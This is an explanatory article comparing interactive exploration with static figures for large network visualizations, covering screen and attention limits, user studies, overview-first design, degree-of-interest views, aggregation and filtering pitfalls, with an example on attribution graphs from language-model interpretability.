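# Interactive exploration versus static presentation of large network visualizations

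## Why a large network cannot be read as one picture

Network visualization is the practice of drawing networks so that people can see how their parts connect. A network, or graph, consists of items, called nodes, and relations between pairs of them, called edges. The nodes might be people, proteins or scientific papers, and the edges their friendships, interactions or citations. In *The State of the Art in Empirical User Evaluation of Graph Visualizations*, Burch, Huang and colleagues write a graph as a pair G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E, a subset of V × V, is the set of edges. An edge may have a direction, as a citation does, and a weight, which is a number such as the strength of the relation.

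A network is usually drawn as a node-link diagram, in which each node is a mark and each edge is a line between two marks. A layout algorithm positions the marks. The most common kind, the force-directed layout, treats edges roughly as springs and makes unconnected nodes repel each other, so connected nodes tend to end up close together. The main alternative is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell for every edge. Matrices suit dense networks and the search for clusters, as Burch and colleagues note, while node-link diagrams suit sparse networks and following paths.

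A node-link diagram of thirty nodes is usually easy to read. With thousands of nodes, the lines merge into a tangle that people in the field call a hairball, and someone has to leave things out. Readers can do this themselves through an interface for exploring the network, or an author can do it beforehand and publish a static figure, whose content and viewpoint readers cannot change. Designers disagree about which serves readers better, and experiments have addressed only part of the disagreement.

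### The arithmetic of 10,000 nodes

A network of 10,000 scientific papers with 30,000 citations among them is too large to show legibly on one ordinary screen. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.07 million pixels, or 207 for each paper, which is a square about 14 pixels on a side. A title of 30 small characters needs roughly 3,000 pixels, so the titles alone would fill 14 screens. If the average citation line is 300 pixels long and one pixel wide, 30,000 of them need 9 million pixels, more than four times what the screen has, so the lines must overlap one another and the nodes.

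A sharper screen would help with some of this. In *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson note that the eye can make out around 200 dots per centimeter at a distance of 50 cm, while a typical display at the time had 40. Matching the eye would take five times as many dots in each direction, or 25 times as many in all. But they warn that even a perfect display would probably make it harder to tell what matters from what doesn't if it showed everything at once.

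The reader's attention is the tighter limit. At one second per edge, a single pass over the 30,000 citations takes more than eight hours. Each citation connects two papers, so a paper has six edges on average. If every paper had exactly six, there would be 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 four-step routes from any one paper that never double back, far more than the roughly seven items a reader can hold in working memory.

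Larger displays can let people read much more data at once. When Yost and North (2006) increased display size from 2 to 32 megapixels and showed people 20 times as much data, completion times only tripled and accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) cite this experiment in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* but doubt that it carries over to networks, because its tasks were fairly simple, such as search and comparison. Searching for an item doesn't require the reader to keep track of connections.

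People can fail to trace connections even in networks that fit easily on a screen. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node, on a 1920 by 1080 pixel display. Participants had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure" but could not interact with the drawing. They were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a network reached 100 nodes at two edges per node, 75 nodes at four, or 50 nodes at six. In the densest networks of 75 nodes or more, accuracy was about 17%, no better than guessing.

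Multiplying out these thresholds gives 200, 300 and 300 edges. This suggests that the number of edges limits readability at least as much as the number of nodes, and the imagined citation network has at least a hundred times as many edges. The experiment also recorded pupil size and brain activity as signs of effort. Most of these rose as the task got harder and then fell. The researchers guess that the fall came from people giving up.

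These thresholds apply to one task, one type of network and one kind of display. Tracing a shortest path requires close reading, while seeing whether the papers fall into a few clumps requires far less. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, so a general audience might well do worse. Hardware can also raise the limit considerably. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (Joos, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of network displays in virtual reality and similar settings, describes an experiment by Ware and Mitchell in which people traced paths with 90% accuracy in networks of 1,000 nodes, drawn in stereoscopic depth and in motion. On a flat display, they reached that accuracy only with 33 nodes. But 1,000 nodes is still a tenth of the imagined network, and a printed page or an ordinary monitor does not provide stereoscopic depth.

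### How small the tested networks are

Almost everything known about how people read network drawings comes from small networks. The 2018 survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues covers 152 experiments published between 1995 and March 2018. The median network had 49.5 nodes and 73 edges. Of these experiments, 121 (80%) included networks of 100 nodes or fewer, and only 56 included larger ones. Another 28 gave no node count, and nearly half of all the experiments gave no edge count.

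Experiments in this literature rarely required people to read a large network whole. Of the 24 experiments with more than 500 nodes, 20 tested tools that pull out a part of the network, such as the neighborhood of one node. Most experiments with such tools do not report how many nodes were on the screen at once, so people who succeeded with a 5,000-node network may have seen only 40 nodes at a time. The largest networks in the survey, with up to 113 million nodes, came from an experiment in which people only rated how similar the drawings looked.

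Interaction is also unevenly spread across network sizes. Eighty of the 152 experiments offered none, and 70 of those 80 used networks of 100 nodes or fewer. Of the 33 experiments with more than 200 nodes, 23 used interaction or aggregation to show only parts of the network. Experiments have mostly tested static drawings on small networks and interactive ones on large networks, so comparing results across experiments can't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the network. Separating them requires an experiment that shows the same network both ways.

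The survey finds that experiments with detailed tasks mostly stay below 200 nodes, but it attributes this to researchers' intuition, so the small sizes shouldn't be taken as a measured limit of human ability. Network sizes cluster at 20, 50 and 100 nodes, which looks like a preference for round numbers. Several of the researchers who wrote the survey had run such experiments, and they recall shrinking a network after a pilot to keep the sessions short. The 2020 experiment was partly a response to the lack of a measured limit.

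Later studies have still mostly used small networks. Joos and colleagues found node counts for 46 experiments with immersive displays, with a median of 120 nodes and a maximum of 7,885. For comparison, the social networks in one widely used research collection average around 310,000 nodes.

### Ways of showing less than everything

All the remedies show less at once, and they differ in what the reader loses. Cockburn and colleagues sort the main interfaces by whether they separate the detailed view from the overview in space, in time, or not at all.

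An overview-plus-detail interface puts the overview and the detail in separate areas of the screen. For the citation network, a large window shows a few dozen papers, and a small picture beside it shows all 10,000, with a rectangle marking the current position. If the small picture is an eighth of the screen's width and height, it has about three pixels per paper, so it can show clumps and empty regions but not individual papers.

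A zooming interface shows the overview and the detail at different times in the same window. The reader first sees the whole network, then magnifies a part until, say, 50 papers fill the screen. If the papers are evenly spread, that takes a magnification of about 14 in each direction, and a 300-pixel line grows to more than twice the width of the screen. Most citations then run off the edge, so the reader has to remember where they lead or go and look. Semantic zoom changes what the interface draws as well as its size, from colored regions for whole fields to dots for papers and then to titles as the reader zooms in.

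Focus-plus-context interfaces keep both in one view. The best-known version, the fisheye view, magnifies the papers around a chosen one and squeezes the other thousands toward the margins. Another version leaves nodes out instead of shrinking them. In 1986 George Furnas proposed to score every item by a degree of interest,

DOI(x | y) = API(x) − D(x, y),

where y is the item in focus, API(x) is the general importance of item x ("a priori interest") and D(x, y) is its distance from the focus. The interface removes items whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose importance runs from 0 to 10, distance is the number of citation steps, and the threshold is 4. A landmark paper of importance 9 that lies four steps away scores 5 and stays. An obscure paper of importance 3 that the focal paper cites directly scores 2 and disappears. Whoever sets the importance scores has thus already made part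 of the selection, even in a view that follows the reader's own focus.

Filtering hides everything that fails a condition. A reader might keep only papers with at least 20 citations and be left with 300. Every edge that touches a hidden paper is hidden too, so two papers connected only through a paper with fewer than 20 citations look unrelated.

Aggregation replaces each group of nodes with one node and merges their edges. The 10,000 papers might become 40 subfields. Forty nodes are easy to place, but they form 780 pairs, and if most of those pairs cite each other, the summary is a smaller hairball. Aggregation also hides differences inside a group. A line between two subfields may stand for 500 citations from many papers or from a handful.

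Designers often combine these methods and add cues, such as coloring the papers that match a search. An author can also filter, aggregate or magnify a network before publishing it as a static figure, but readers then can't adjust the result.

### Three meanings of "interactive"

Interaction covers at least three kinds of control. Viewers can move the view by panning, zooming or rotating, which leaves the drawing itself unchanged. They can change what the display shows, for instance by filtering, expanding a group into its members or asking for a new layout. They can also control the pace, for instance by pausing an animation, replaying it or stepping through it frame by frame.

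They can occur separately. A scanned map on a screen offers only the first, and a film with a pause button offers only the third. Motion doesn't imply control either. Many zooming interfaces animate the change from one level to another, and the user only watches until the animation ends. Cockburn and colleagues collect advice that these animations should last between 0.3 and 1 second.

Researchers define interaction differently. Joos and colleagues required only navigation, so a system qualified if users could move the view. Of the 87 applications they reviewed, 30 let users filter and 12 let them aggregate. The 2018 survey lists eight types of interaction, including exploring, filtering, rearranging and adjusting the level of detail, but control of pace is not one of them. A finding that "interaction helped" may therefore refer to a pause button, a zoom wheel or a filter, and there is little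 reason to expect these to help in the same way.

### An example from AI research

The problem is especially severe for attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use in *Circuit Tracing* to study language models. An attribution graph is a directed graph of what happens inside a model as it responds to one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions or units inside the model that are active on a recognizable kind of input or promote a recognizable output. One feature, for example, responds to the word "digital". The edges are estimates of how strongly one feature affects another or the output. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, and after pruning, which removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges has 40 edges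 per node, while participants in the path-finding experiment were already failing at six. Attribution graphs are also directed, and only 33 of the 152 experiments in the 2018 survey used directed networks. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive browser for these graphs, and they also publish simplified diagrams in which one box, a supernode, stands for a group of features that play the same role on the prompt.

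### Three places to begin

Designers have three main views on where the reader of a large network should start. The first is that readers should start with an overview, because they cannot choose a part sensibly until they know what there is to choose from. The second is that they should start with a question or a single node and expand the view from there, because a picture of the whole network is mostly clutter to someone with a particular question. The third is that an author who already understands the network should choose what to show and fix it in a figure, so that every reader sees the same evidence for the author's claim.

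## The case for starting from an overview

The best-known argument for starting from an overview is a rule of interface design from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." Shneiderman had rediscovered the rule in ten projects, and he meant it for many kinds of collections, including lists, maps and networks.

Shneiderman wanted interfaces to support seven tasks, and the rule names four of them. In the citation network of 10,000 papers, a user gains an overview by seeing the whole collection, zooms in on papers that look interesting, filters out the ones that don't, and clicks on a remaining paper for details such as its abstract. The fifth task is relating, which means viewing relationships among items, for example by selecting an author and highlighting everything that person wrote. The last two are keeping a history of the user's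 actions, so that the user can undo, replay or refine them, and extracting part of the collection, or the settings that produced it, for use elsewhere. He noted that most prototypes kept no history and very few could extract anything.

He favored the visual approach mainly because people take in pictures quickly. He argued that vision can potentially carry more information than any other sense, and that users can rapidly scan, recognize and recall images and notice changes in size, color, shape or movement. Interfaces made mostly of text left this ability unused. A picture of the whole also helps users orient themselves, lets them select a region by pointing at it, and can reveal clusters, gaps and outliers.

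The best reason to start from an overview is probably that it shows clusters and gaps. People can't search for a field they have never heard of, and a list of search results doesn't show what a collection lacks. Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011), in *The notion of overview in information visualization*, quote Greene and colleagues, who expect a good overview to show at once how large a collection is, how its objects relate and what kinds of objects are missing. Knowing the size of the whole also helps readers judge a part, since 40 papers on a subject would be most of a field of 50 but under 1% of a field of 5,000. Craft and Cairns, in *Beyond Guidelines* (2005), add that users who see the main features first can filter out the rest sooner, and that zooming back out restores context they have forgotten.

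Shneiderman did not think a picture was always the best place to start. He wrote that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map of the United States. His argument for starting from an overview is strongest for readers who don't yet know what they are looking for.

### Building an overview of 10,000 papers

Overviews of the citation network usually aggregate it in several layers. A clustering algorithm first looks for groups of papers with many citations within each group and few between groups. It then splits large groups or merges small ones to form a hierarchy. If every group has ten children, the network divides into ten fields of 1,000 papers each, each field into ten subfields of 100 papers, and each subfield into ten topics of ten papers.

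The program then draws one level of the hierarchy and sums the edges between groups. Let w(a, b) be 1 if there is a citation between papers a and b, and 0 if there isn't. The line between groups A and B then has the weight

W(A, B) = Σ w(a, b), summed over every paper a in A and every paper b in B.

If 24,000 of the 30,000 citations connect papers in the same field, they disappear from the top level, because each field is now a single mark. The remaining 6,000 connect papers in different fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs, so each line represents 133 citations on average, and the program can draw thicker lines for pairs with more citations.

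| Level drawn | Marks on the screen | Papers per mark | Most lines possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 10 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Subfields | 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Topics | 1,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| Papers | 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 |

Only the top level is sure to be readable. A hundred subfields can have thousands of lines between them, and a drawing of all the topics may be almost as tangled as the original. Readers therefore need a way to open one group while the others stay closed.

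Clicking on a field replaces it with its ten subfields, which leaves 9 + 10 = 19 marks on the screen. Opening a subfield gives 28 marks, and opening one of its topics gives 37. Those 37 marks are ten papers, nine topics, nine subfields and nine fields, and they represent 10 + 90 + 900 + 9,000 = 10,000 papers. The reader has reached individual papers in three clicks, and the whole network is still on the screen.

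The number of lines also stays manageable, up to a point. The 27 closed groups form 351 pairs, each joined by at most one line. If each of the ten visible papers has six citations, they add at most 60 more, for a total of 411. That is a small fraction of 30,000, but more than the 200 to 300 edges at which most participants in the experiment by Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues failed to find shortest paths. The total is lower when some groups have no citations between them, so the method works best on networks that divide cleanly into groups.

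*ASK-GraphView* (2006) describes a system of this kind for networks of up to 16 million edges. A series of clustering algorithms builds the hierarchy, and users open individual clusters from the top down. They can also filter, color and annotate what they see. The designers made the system handle networks this large by lowering their requirements for interactivity. Shneiderman had wanted filters to update the display within 100 milliseconds, even with tens of thousands of items on screen. Designers may have to give up some of that speed to cover networks of this size.

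The same approach works for a matrix. *ZAME*, by Elmqvist, Do and colleagues, aggregates a matrix at several scales and lets users zoom from an overview down to the most detailed view. One of its examples is a protein interaction network with 100,000 nodes and 1,000,000 edges. Drawn in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the matrix for this network has 10,000 cells for every pixel, so each pixel has to summarize a block of possible edges. Because a matrix has no crossing lines, it is easier to keep legible than a node-link overview of the same size.

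### When the drawing should change

With semantic zoom, groups can open as the reader zooms in on a region, so the reader doesn't have to click on them. Hornbæk and Hertzum contrast two ways of shrinking an overview to fit the screen. Geometric shrinking reduces everything by the same factor, like a photo thumbnail. Semantic shrinking keeps some features, such as structure or landmarks, and discards others.

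A program with semantic zoom needs a rule for when to switch levels, and one simple rule is to draw labels only when there is room for them. Suppose that labels may cover a tenth of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen and that each label needs 3,000 pixels. The screen then has room for 69 labels, so the program can label the ten fields from the start. Magnifying the drawing m times in each direction leaves 1/m² of it in view. If the marks are evenly spread, labels for the 100 subfields therefore fit at a magnification of about 1.2, labels for the topics at about 3.8 and titles of papers at about 12.

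Interfaces differ in how easily they reach a magnification of 12. Shneiderman put the range for an overview with a separate detail view at 3 to 30 times, and noted that intermediate views could extend it. Fisheye prototypes at the time reached only about 5 times, which in the example is enough to read topic labels but not paper titles.

Each change of level also interrupts a reader who is following a line between two fields. A dozen thinner lines between their subfields suddenly replace it, and the reader has to work out which of them made up the original. Geometric zoom avoids this problem because it resizes the same lines instead of replacing them.

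### Paths that exist only in the overview

Summed edges can mislead readers who trace paths along them. Suppose genetics and statistics have 133 citations between them, and statistics and economics have another 133. The overview shows a two-step path from genetics to economics through statistics, but a two-step path between papers exists only if some statistics paper has citation links to both of the other fields.

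Statistics papers cited by both genetics and economics papers may be rare. If the 133 citations from each field fall at random on the 1,000 statistics papers, the expected number of two-step paths is 133 × 133 / 1,000, or about 18. Nearly all of the million possible pairs of a genetics paper and an economics paper therefore lack the short path that appears in the drawing. If the genetics papers cite only statistics papers on family trees and the economics papers cite only those on auctions, there are no such paths.

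Longer paths may still run through citations among the statistics papers. A grouping is path-preserving if every group is internally connected, because any path between groups then corresponds to some path between nodes, though perhaps a much longer one. This guarantee may not hold when links have a direction. Papers usually cite only earlier papers, so a reader who follows a citation to an old statistics paper can't reach a newer one by following further citations. Supernodes in an attribution graph also group nodes in a directed network, so they can suggest false paths in the same way.

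In *The readability of Path-Preserving Clusterings of Graphs* (2010), Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud tested path-preserving groups on users. The groups were opaque, so they hid the nodes inside. Over all tasks, the experiment found no significant difference between drawings with and without groups. Grouping could improve performance when the network was highly connected. It also helped with questions about the network as a whole when the network was large enough and reduced to a few groups, but under those conditions it could make people worse at questions about the attributes of particular nodes. These results make sense because replacing 1,000 papers with one mark removes many lines but also hides any paper the reader may want to ask about.

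### Choosing the groups and their positions

The hierarchy is a design choice, but readers may mistake it for a fact about the network. A designer could group the 10,000 papers by citation, journal, decade or the first author's country. Each grouping gives a different top level, and papers that are close together in one can be far apart in another. A reader who sees only one grouping cannot tell which clusters would also appear in the others.

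*GrouseFlocks* (2008) describes a system that lets users build and change the hierarchy themselves. They can select nodes by hand or by patterns in the data attached to the nodes, turn the selection into a group, and compare several hierarchies of the same network. The system responds within seconds. This improves on a single fixed hierarchy, but it shifts some of the work to users. Someone who chooses to group papers by decade already has a question about time, so the overview is no longer quite the first step.

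Positions can mislead in a similar way. Oddo, Sowy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Syndesmoscope* that both node-link diagrams and matrices can show very different patterns for the same network, depending on the layout algorithm or the order of the rows. This weakens one of the main arguments for overviews. Unlike an empty region on a map of a country, which means that few people live there, an empty region in a force-directed drawing may only mean that the algorithm pushed two groups apart.

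Oddo and colleagues respond with a system that shows four views of a network side by side. Selecting nodes in one view highlights them in the others. Two of the views always draw the same pattern of connections the same way, regardless of how the nodes are named. One of these, kSnakes, arranges nodes by how densely connected their core is. It repeatedly removes the least connected nodes and records when each one drops out, so nodes in the densest core go last. A cluster that appears in several views is less likely to be an accident of layout. The researchers support the system with examples from a collection of 72 networks. These show what people who know the system well can find with it, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with new users.

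### What the rule rests on

Shneiderman's own evidence for putting the overview first was mostly experience. The two experiments he described in his 1996 paper both tested ways of filtering. In one, 18 chemistry students worked faster and made fewer errors when they explored the periodic table with sliders than when they filled in a form. In the other, 20 people with little experience of Boolean logic (combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not") understood and wrote queries better with a diagram of water flowing through filters than with text. Neither experiment compared starting from an overview with starting somewhere else. The ten projects behind the rule are evidence of what an experienced designer kept finding useful, but he didn't say how many projects didn't fit the rule.

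Later designers treated the rule as better established than it was. Craft and Cairns collected 52 works that cited the 1996 paper. Of these, 34 described new systems, seven proposed methods, six were evaluations, four classified visualization techniques, and one was a general editorial. The works on new systems generally cited the rule to justify their designs, but they rarely explained why they had chosen it, and many didn't say how they had applied it. Craft and Cairns found no obvious study validating the rule.

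Some of the evaluations were circular. Wiss and Carr assessed three 3D displays of hierarchies by checking which of Shneiderman's seven tasks each one supported, which tests whether a display follows his recommendations but not whether following them helps anyone. Craft and Cairns were still sympathetic to the rule. They took the many useful systems built with it as evidence that it is effective, and they wanted formal research to establish where it works and where it doesn't. The evidence from existing systems is weak because there is no matching set of systems built without the rule to compare them with.

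Hornbæk and Hertzum found a more basic problem with the word "overview". From 3,945 papers published in three journals and two conference series between 2000 and 2008, they selected 60 about overviews and classified all 1,391 sentences containing the word. It referred to a component of the screen, such as a small map in a corner, in 1,126 sentences (81%). It referred to something the user gains, such as an awareness of what a collection contains, in only 190 (14%). The remaining 5% were unclear or used the word in an unrelated sense. The two researchers classified the sentences independently, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

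A designer can put an overview on the screen, and the user can look at it and learn nothing. Hornbæk and Hertzum concluded that researchers often assume the interface component produces the awareness, and they traced the ambiguity between the two meanings to Shneiderman. He defined the task as gaining an overview of the entire collection, which happens to a user, but his examples were all parts of interfaces. Nine of the 60 papers cited his rule as their definition of an overview, and most of the others gave no definition.

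The review also casts some doubt on whether an overview has to come first. Of the 63 sentences that mentioned when users acquire an overview, 32 placed it at the beginning of a task and 31 described it as something users maintain throughout. Hornbæk and Hertzum cite psychological research that offers some support for both positions. In some experiments, people perceived the global features of a scene earlier or with less effort than the local ones. In other studies, people built up an adequate awareness of a situation by working with its details.

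Sixteen of the 60 papers compared interfaces with and without an overview, making 23 comparisons in total. Users were faster with the overview in 11 of the 22 comparisons that measured time, and slower in four. They were more satisfied with it in nine of the 15 that measured satisfaction, but more accurate in only two of the 17 that measured errors, and less accurate in three. However, the experiments were poorly suited to testing the main advantage of an overview, which is that it can reveal clusters users weren't looking for. About two-thirds of the tasks involved navigation or exploration, and the navigation tasks were simple and brief, with a median length of 80 seconds. Only 11 of the 24 papers with laboratory experiments measured what users had learned or how good their solutions were.

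### Advice for designers

Shneiderman could fairly reply that he offered the rule as "only a starting point", not as a finding. He ended by writing that the new visual tools still had to be "tamed and validated". According to Craft and Cairns, he described his ideas as descriptive and explanatory, and did not mean them as prescriptions. Hornbæk and Hertzum read the rule as advice to designers rather than an account of how people think. On this reading, most of the criticism applies to people who cited the rule as if someone had tested it.

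The reply shows that Shneiderman did not overclaim, but his advice still has to work on the kind of data a designer has. *GuidelineExplorer* (Guckes, Eisenhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a guideline that failed on different data even though an experiment supported it. Holten and colleagues had found that edges that taper from one end to the other make direction easier to read. When von Landesberger and colleagues tried them on a network of people's movements, the edges covered one another, because the network was denser and geography fixed the positions of its nodes. Shneiderman's rule is much broader than advice about edge shape, and in the paper that introduced it he called network visualization "an old but still imperfect art". There is little reason to assume that a rule drawn from ten assorted projects applies equally to every large network.

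The rule is also easier to defend as advice to designers than as advice to readers. A designer can use the seven tasks as a checklist and provide an overview for anyone who wants one, without requiring every reader to look at it first. A citation browser could support all seven tasks and still open with a search box, which would suit a visitor who already knows the name New Orleans.

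## The case for starting from a question

Many people come to a large network already knowing which part of it they care about. A fraud analyst wants to see what connects to one suspicious bank account, and a programmer about to change a piece of code wants to know what depends on it. Van Ham and Perer, in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009), use these examples to argue that an overview is of little use to such people, though they accept that it suits others, such as a social scientist looking for cliques. But drawings of very large networks are often tangled, and when clustering simplifies them, it isn't always clear what a cluster means.

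Their second argument is practical. A dataset that many analysts share on a central server can be too large to send to each of them. Privacy rules can also keep the designers from seeing all of the data, so they can't compute an overview in advance. Faster hardware has made size less of a problem since 2009, but it hasn't eased the privacy limits on access.

In one proposed interface, the user searches for a node, the program shows it with its most relevant surroundings, and the user expands the view in directions that look promising. An earlier system, *TreePlus*, also starts from one node and grows a tree-shaped drawing around it, under the motto "Plant a seed and watch it grow." Its designers meant it to complement overviews, which they thought revealed clusters well but often little else.

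The hard part is choosing which neighbors to show around the starting point. If every paper in the imagined citation network has six citation links, at most 37 papers are within two steps of any one paper, counting the paper itself. But real networks have hubs. The most cited decisions in van Ham and Perer's legal data have over 3,600 citations each. Clicking on one could fill the screen, so the program needs a way to rank the neighbors.

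### Importance minus distance

The usual ranking is by degree of interest. *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) based this measure partly on how people describe familiar things. Furnas asked people in New Jersey and Texas to list ten states that the child of a newly arrived immigrant family should know about. Both groups named major states such as New York and California, but Texans also tended to add nearby states such as Arkansas, and New Jerseyans tended to add Connecticut. People seemed to choose states that were either important or nearby, so Furnas scored each item by its importance minus its distance from the focus.

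A small catalog shows how the score works. It has three fields, each with three subfields of three papers. Together with a root that stands for the whole catalog, that makes a tree of 40 nodes, the same shape as Furnas's own example. He treats nodes near the root as more important, so a node's importance is minus its distance from the root:

DOI(x | y) = −d(x, root) − d(x, y),

where y is the paper in focus and d counts steps along the branches. The focal paper is three steps from the root and none from itself, so it scores −3. Its subfield is two steps from the root and one from the focus, which also gives −3. Another field is one step from the root but four from the focus, so it scores −5.

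| Score | Nodes with this score | Number | Total shown at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | The focal paper, its subfield, its field and the root | 4 | 4 |
| −5 | Two papers in the same subfield, two other subfields in the same field, two other fields | 6 | 10 |
| −7 | Six other papers in the same field, six subfields in the other fields | 12 | 22 |
| −9 | All 18 papers in the other fields | 18 | 40 |

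The program uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that they are negative. A cutoff of −5 leaves ten nodes, with individual papers near the focus and only whole fields far from it.

The savings grow with the size of the tree. The hierarchy of 10,000 papers, with ten branches at every level, has 11,111 nodes including the groups and the root. The equivalent cutoff leaves 41 of them, which are the 37 marks a reader could reach from the top in three clicks, plus the root and the three groups opened along the way. In a tree, then, a reader who starts from a paper can end up with almost the same view as one who starts from an overview, without having to know which field to open.

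Furnas tested degree-of-interest views on 20 people, using a botanical classification they didn't know. They saw views of two places in the file and had to decide which place came first. With two ordinary windows of 22 consecutive lines, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reached 64% with one ordinary window and one degree-of-interest view, and 75% with two degree-of-interest views. Furnas attributed the gain to his views containing the structure needed for the answer. Because the ordinary windows gave almost no context, the test shows that context helps, but not that a question is a better starting point than an overview.

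### Adapting the score to networks

A simple cutoff works less well on networks than on trees. In the catalog, every group scores at least as high as anything inside it, so the nodes that pass the cutoff always form one connected piece. In a network, the cutoff may keep a landmark paper four steps from the focus but remove all the papers between them, and the reader then can't tell how the two are related.

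Van Ham and Perer made three changes to deal with this. They first added the user's search to the score:

DOI(x | y, z) = API(x) + UI(x, z) − D(x, y).

Here z is the search, and UI(x, z), for "user interest", measures how well node x matches it. As before, API(x) is the node's general importance and D(x, y) is its distance from the focus. (The distance term has a plus sign in their paper, but they also intend interest to fall with distance.) In the earlier example, an obscure paper next to the focus scored 2 and a distant landmark scored 5. If matching the search adds 5 points to the obscure paper's score, it now ranks above the landmark, with 7.

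The second change replaces the cutoff with a procedure that keeps the view connected. The program starts with the focal node and lists its neighbors. It adds the highest-scoring node on the list to the view, adds that node's neighbors to the list, and repeats until the view reaches a set size. Van Ham and Perer call this a greedy method because it takes the best candidate at each step. It doesn't guarantee the best view, but checking every connected view of that size would take too long.

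A greedy method can miss an important node that lies behind a dull one. The third change therefore lets importance spread along edges. If all edges count equally, a node's new importance is

API′(x) = max(API(x), γ × the highest API′ among its neighbors),

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Search matches spread in the same way.

Suppose the focal paper has an importance of 5 and connects to papers A and B. A also connects to C, which is a landmark, and B connects to D. No paper matches the search, and γ is 0.5.

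| Paper | Steps from focus | Own importance | Score without spreading | Score with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the view has room for four papers, the program without spreading adds B, then D, then A, and never reaches the landmark, C. With spreading, A receives half of C's importance because it leads to C. The program then adds A first, C second and B third, even though A is still a minor paper.

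Clicking on a node adds its N most interesting hidden neighbors to the view, and clicking again adds the next N. If N is 10, a case with 3,600 citations takes 360 clicks to open completely, so in practice the ranking determines which neighbors people see. To hint at what is still hidden, the interface labels each node with its number of neighbors, draws fading lines toward some of the hidden ones, and highlights the few most promising directions. Van Ham and Perer recommend highlighting fewer than five, so that users don't face too many choices.

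### A search through 300,000 court cases

Van Ham and Perer tried their system on over 300,000 US federal court decisions, with about 3.3 million citations among them. They gave more importance to Supreme Court decisions and frequently cited cases. A search took about 15 seconds on a laptop of the time, and producing a view took up to three more. Users could adjust the relative weights of importance, search matches and distance with sliders.

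In one of their examples, a legal analyst searched for "religion AND discrimination" and chose a 1980 decision about a firing. The view included three relevant Supreme Court decisions. One of them, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, neither matched the search nor had a direct citation link to the chosen case. The program included it because other courts had cited it often and it was close to the chosen case in the network. Three highlighted edges also led to two more Supreme Court decisions on discrimination. A drawing of every case within two citation links of the chosen one would have had 2,345 nodes.

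In another search, for "evolution", the analyst picked a recent case that turned out to be about the "evolution of common law". The cases about evolution and creationism were seven steps away from it in the network. A list of search results wouldn't have shown that distance, so this example is a good argument for drawing the context.

The evidence is thin, however. Van Ham and Perer describe four such sessions with an unnamed analyst, call them anecdotal, and say that they themselves are not legal experts. They also report that looking for one specific citation can be awkward, because the program brings in cases by interest, and that edges are still hard to follow in dense clusters, even in a view of 25 cases about the American flag. Users may also find it hard to tell where they are in the whole collection, so van Ham and Perer suggest labels at the edge of the view that give the distance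 to landmark cases, like road signs.

Later work shows that people will use such a system in their jobs. *Unearthing People from the SaND* (Perer, Guy and colleagues, 2011) describes SaNDVis, a tool for finding colleagues in a large company. The user types a topic and sees a network of the 25 best matches, out of almost 450,000 people with 73 million relationships. *The Longitudinal Use of SaNDVis* (Perer, Guy and colleagues, 2013) reports on a 22-month deployment to more than 2,300 users, studied through logs and interviews. A deployment on that scale is much better evidence of demand than four stories, but it doesn't show whether those users would have learned more from an overview.

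### What a threshold hides

A simpler way to reduce a network is to hide every edge whose absolute weight |w| is below a threshold t. The program usually also drops any node left without edges, and users can often set t with a slider. This works well when a few heavy edges account for most of what matters, but it can fail badly when many light edges matter in combination.

Suppose account A sends $5,000 to each of 40 other accounts, and each of them passes its $5,000 on to account B. Account C sends B $50,000 in a single payment. If a fraud analyst hides all payments below $10,000, the 80 small payments disappear and C looks like B's only source of money, even though $200,000 of the $250,000 B received came from A.

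Moving the slider doesn't help much. The small payments stay hidden until the threshold drops to $5,000, and then all 80 reappear with every other payment of at least that size in the network, possibly many thousands. The filter can also mislead in the opposite direction. If B had returned C's money in ten payments of $5,000, the display would still show C as a major source.

Filtering fails here because it tests each edge separately. If the program first merged the 40 accounts into one node, the two remaining edges would each carry $200,000 and easily pass the filter. But the program would need a criterion for merging those accounts, such as a shared sender and receiver. Pruning an attribution graph carries the same risk, since many small effects can add up there too.

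A degree-of-interest score doesn't solve the problem by itself. Van Ham and Perer allow edge weights to change the length of a path, but distance still means the length of the shortest path, so A is just as close to B through one go-between as through 40. The hints help because the number on B shows that it has 41 neighbors. If a click brings in only five of them, the analyst can see that 36 are missing. A display that shows only the filtered edges gives no sign that any neighbors are missing.

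### Filtering in the Helveg studies

Two studies of Helveg, a tool that draws C# programs as node-link diagrams, examined how well filtering works as the main way to make a network readable. The nodes are projects, types, methods and other pieces of code, and the edges show relations such as which type contains which method. Štěpánek, Kuťák and colleagues wrote in *Interactive Diagrams for Software Documentation* (2024) that static diagrams of whole projects typically end up as hairballs or leave out critical details. They relied mainly on filters because programmers and students in an earlier survey had asked for filtering more than any other feature.

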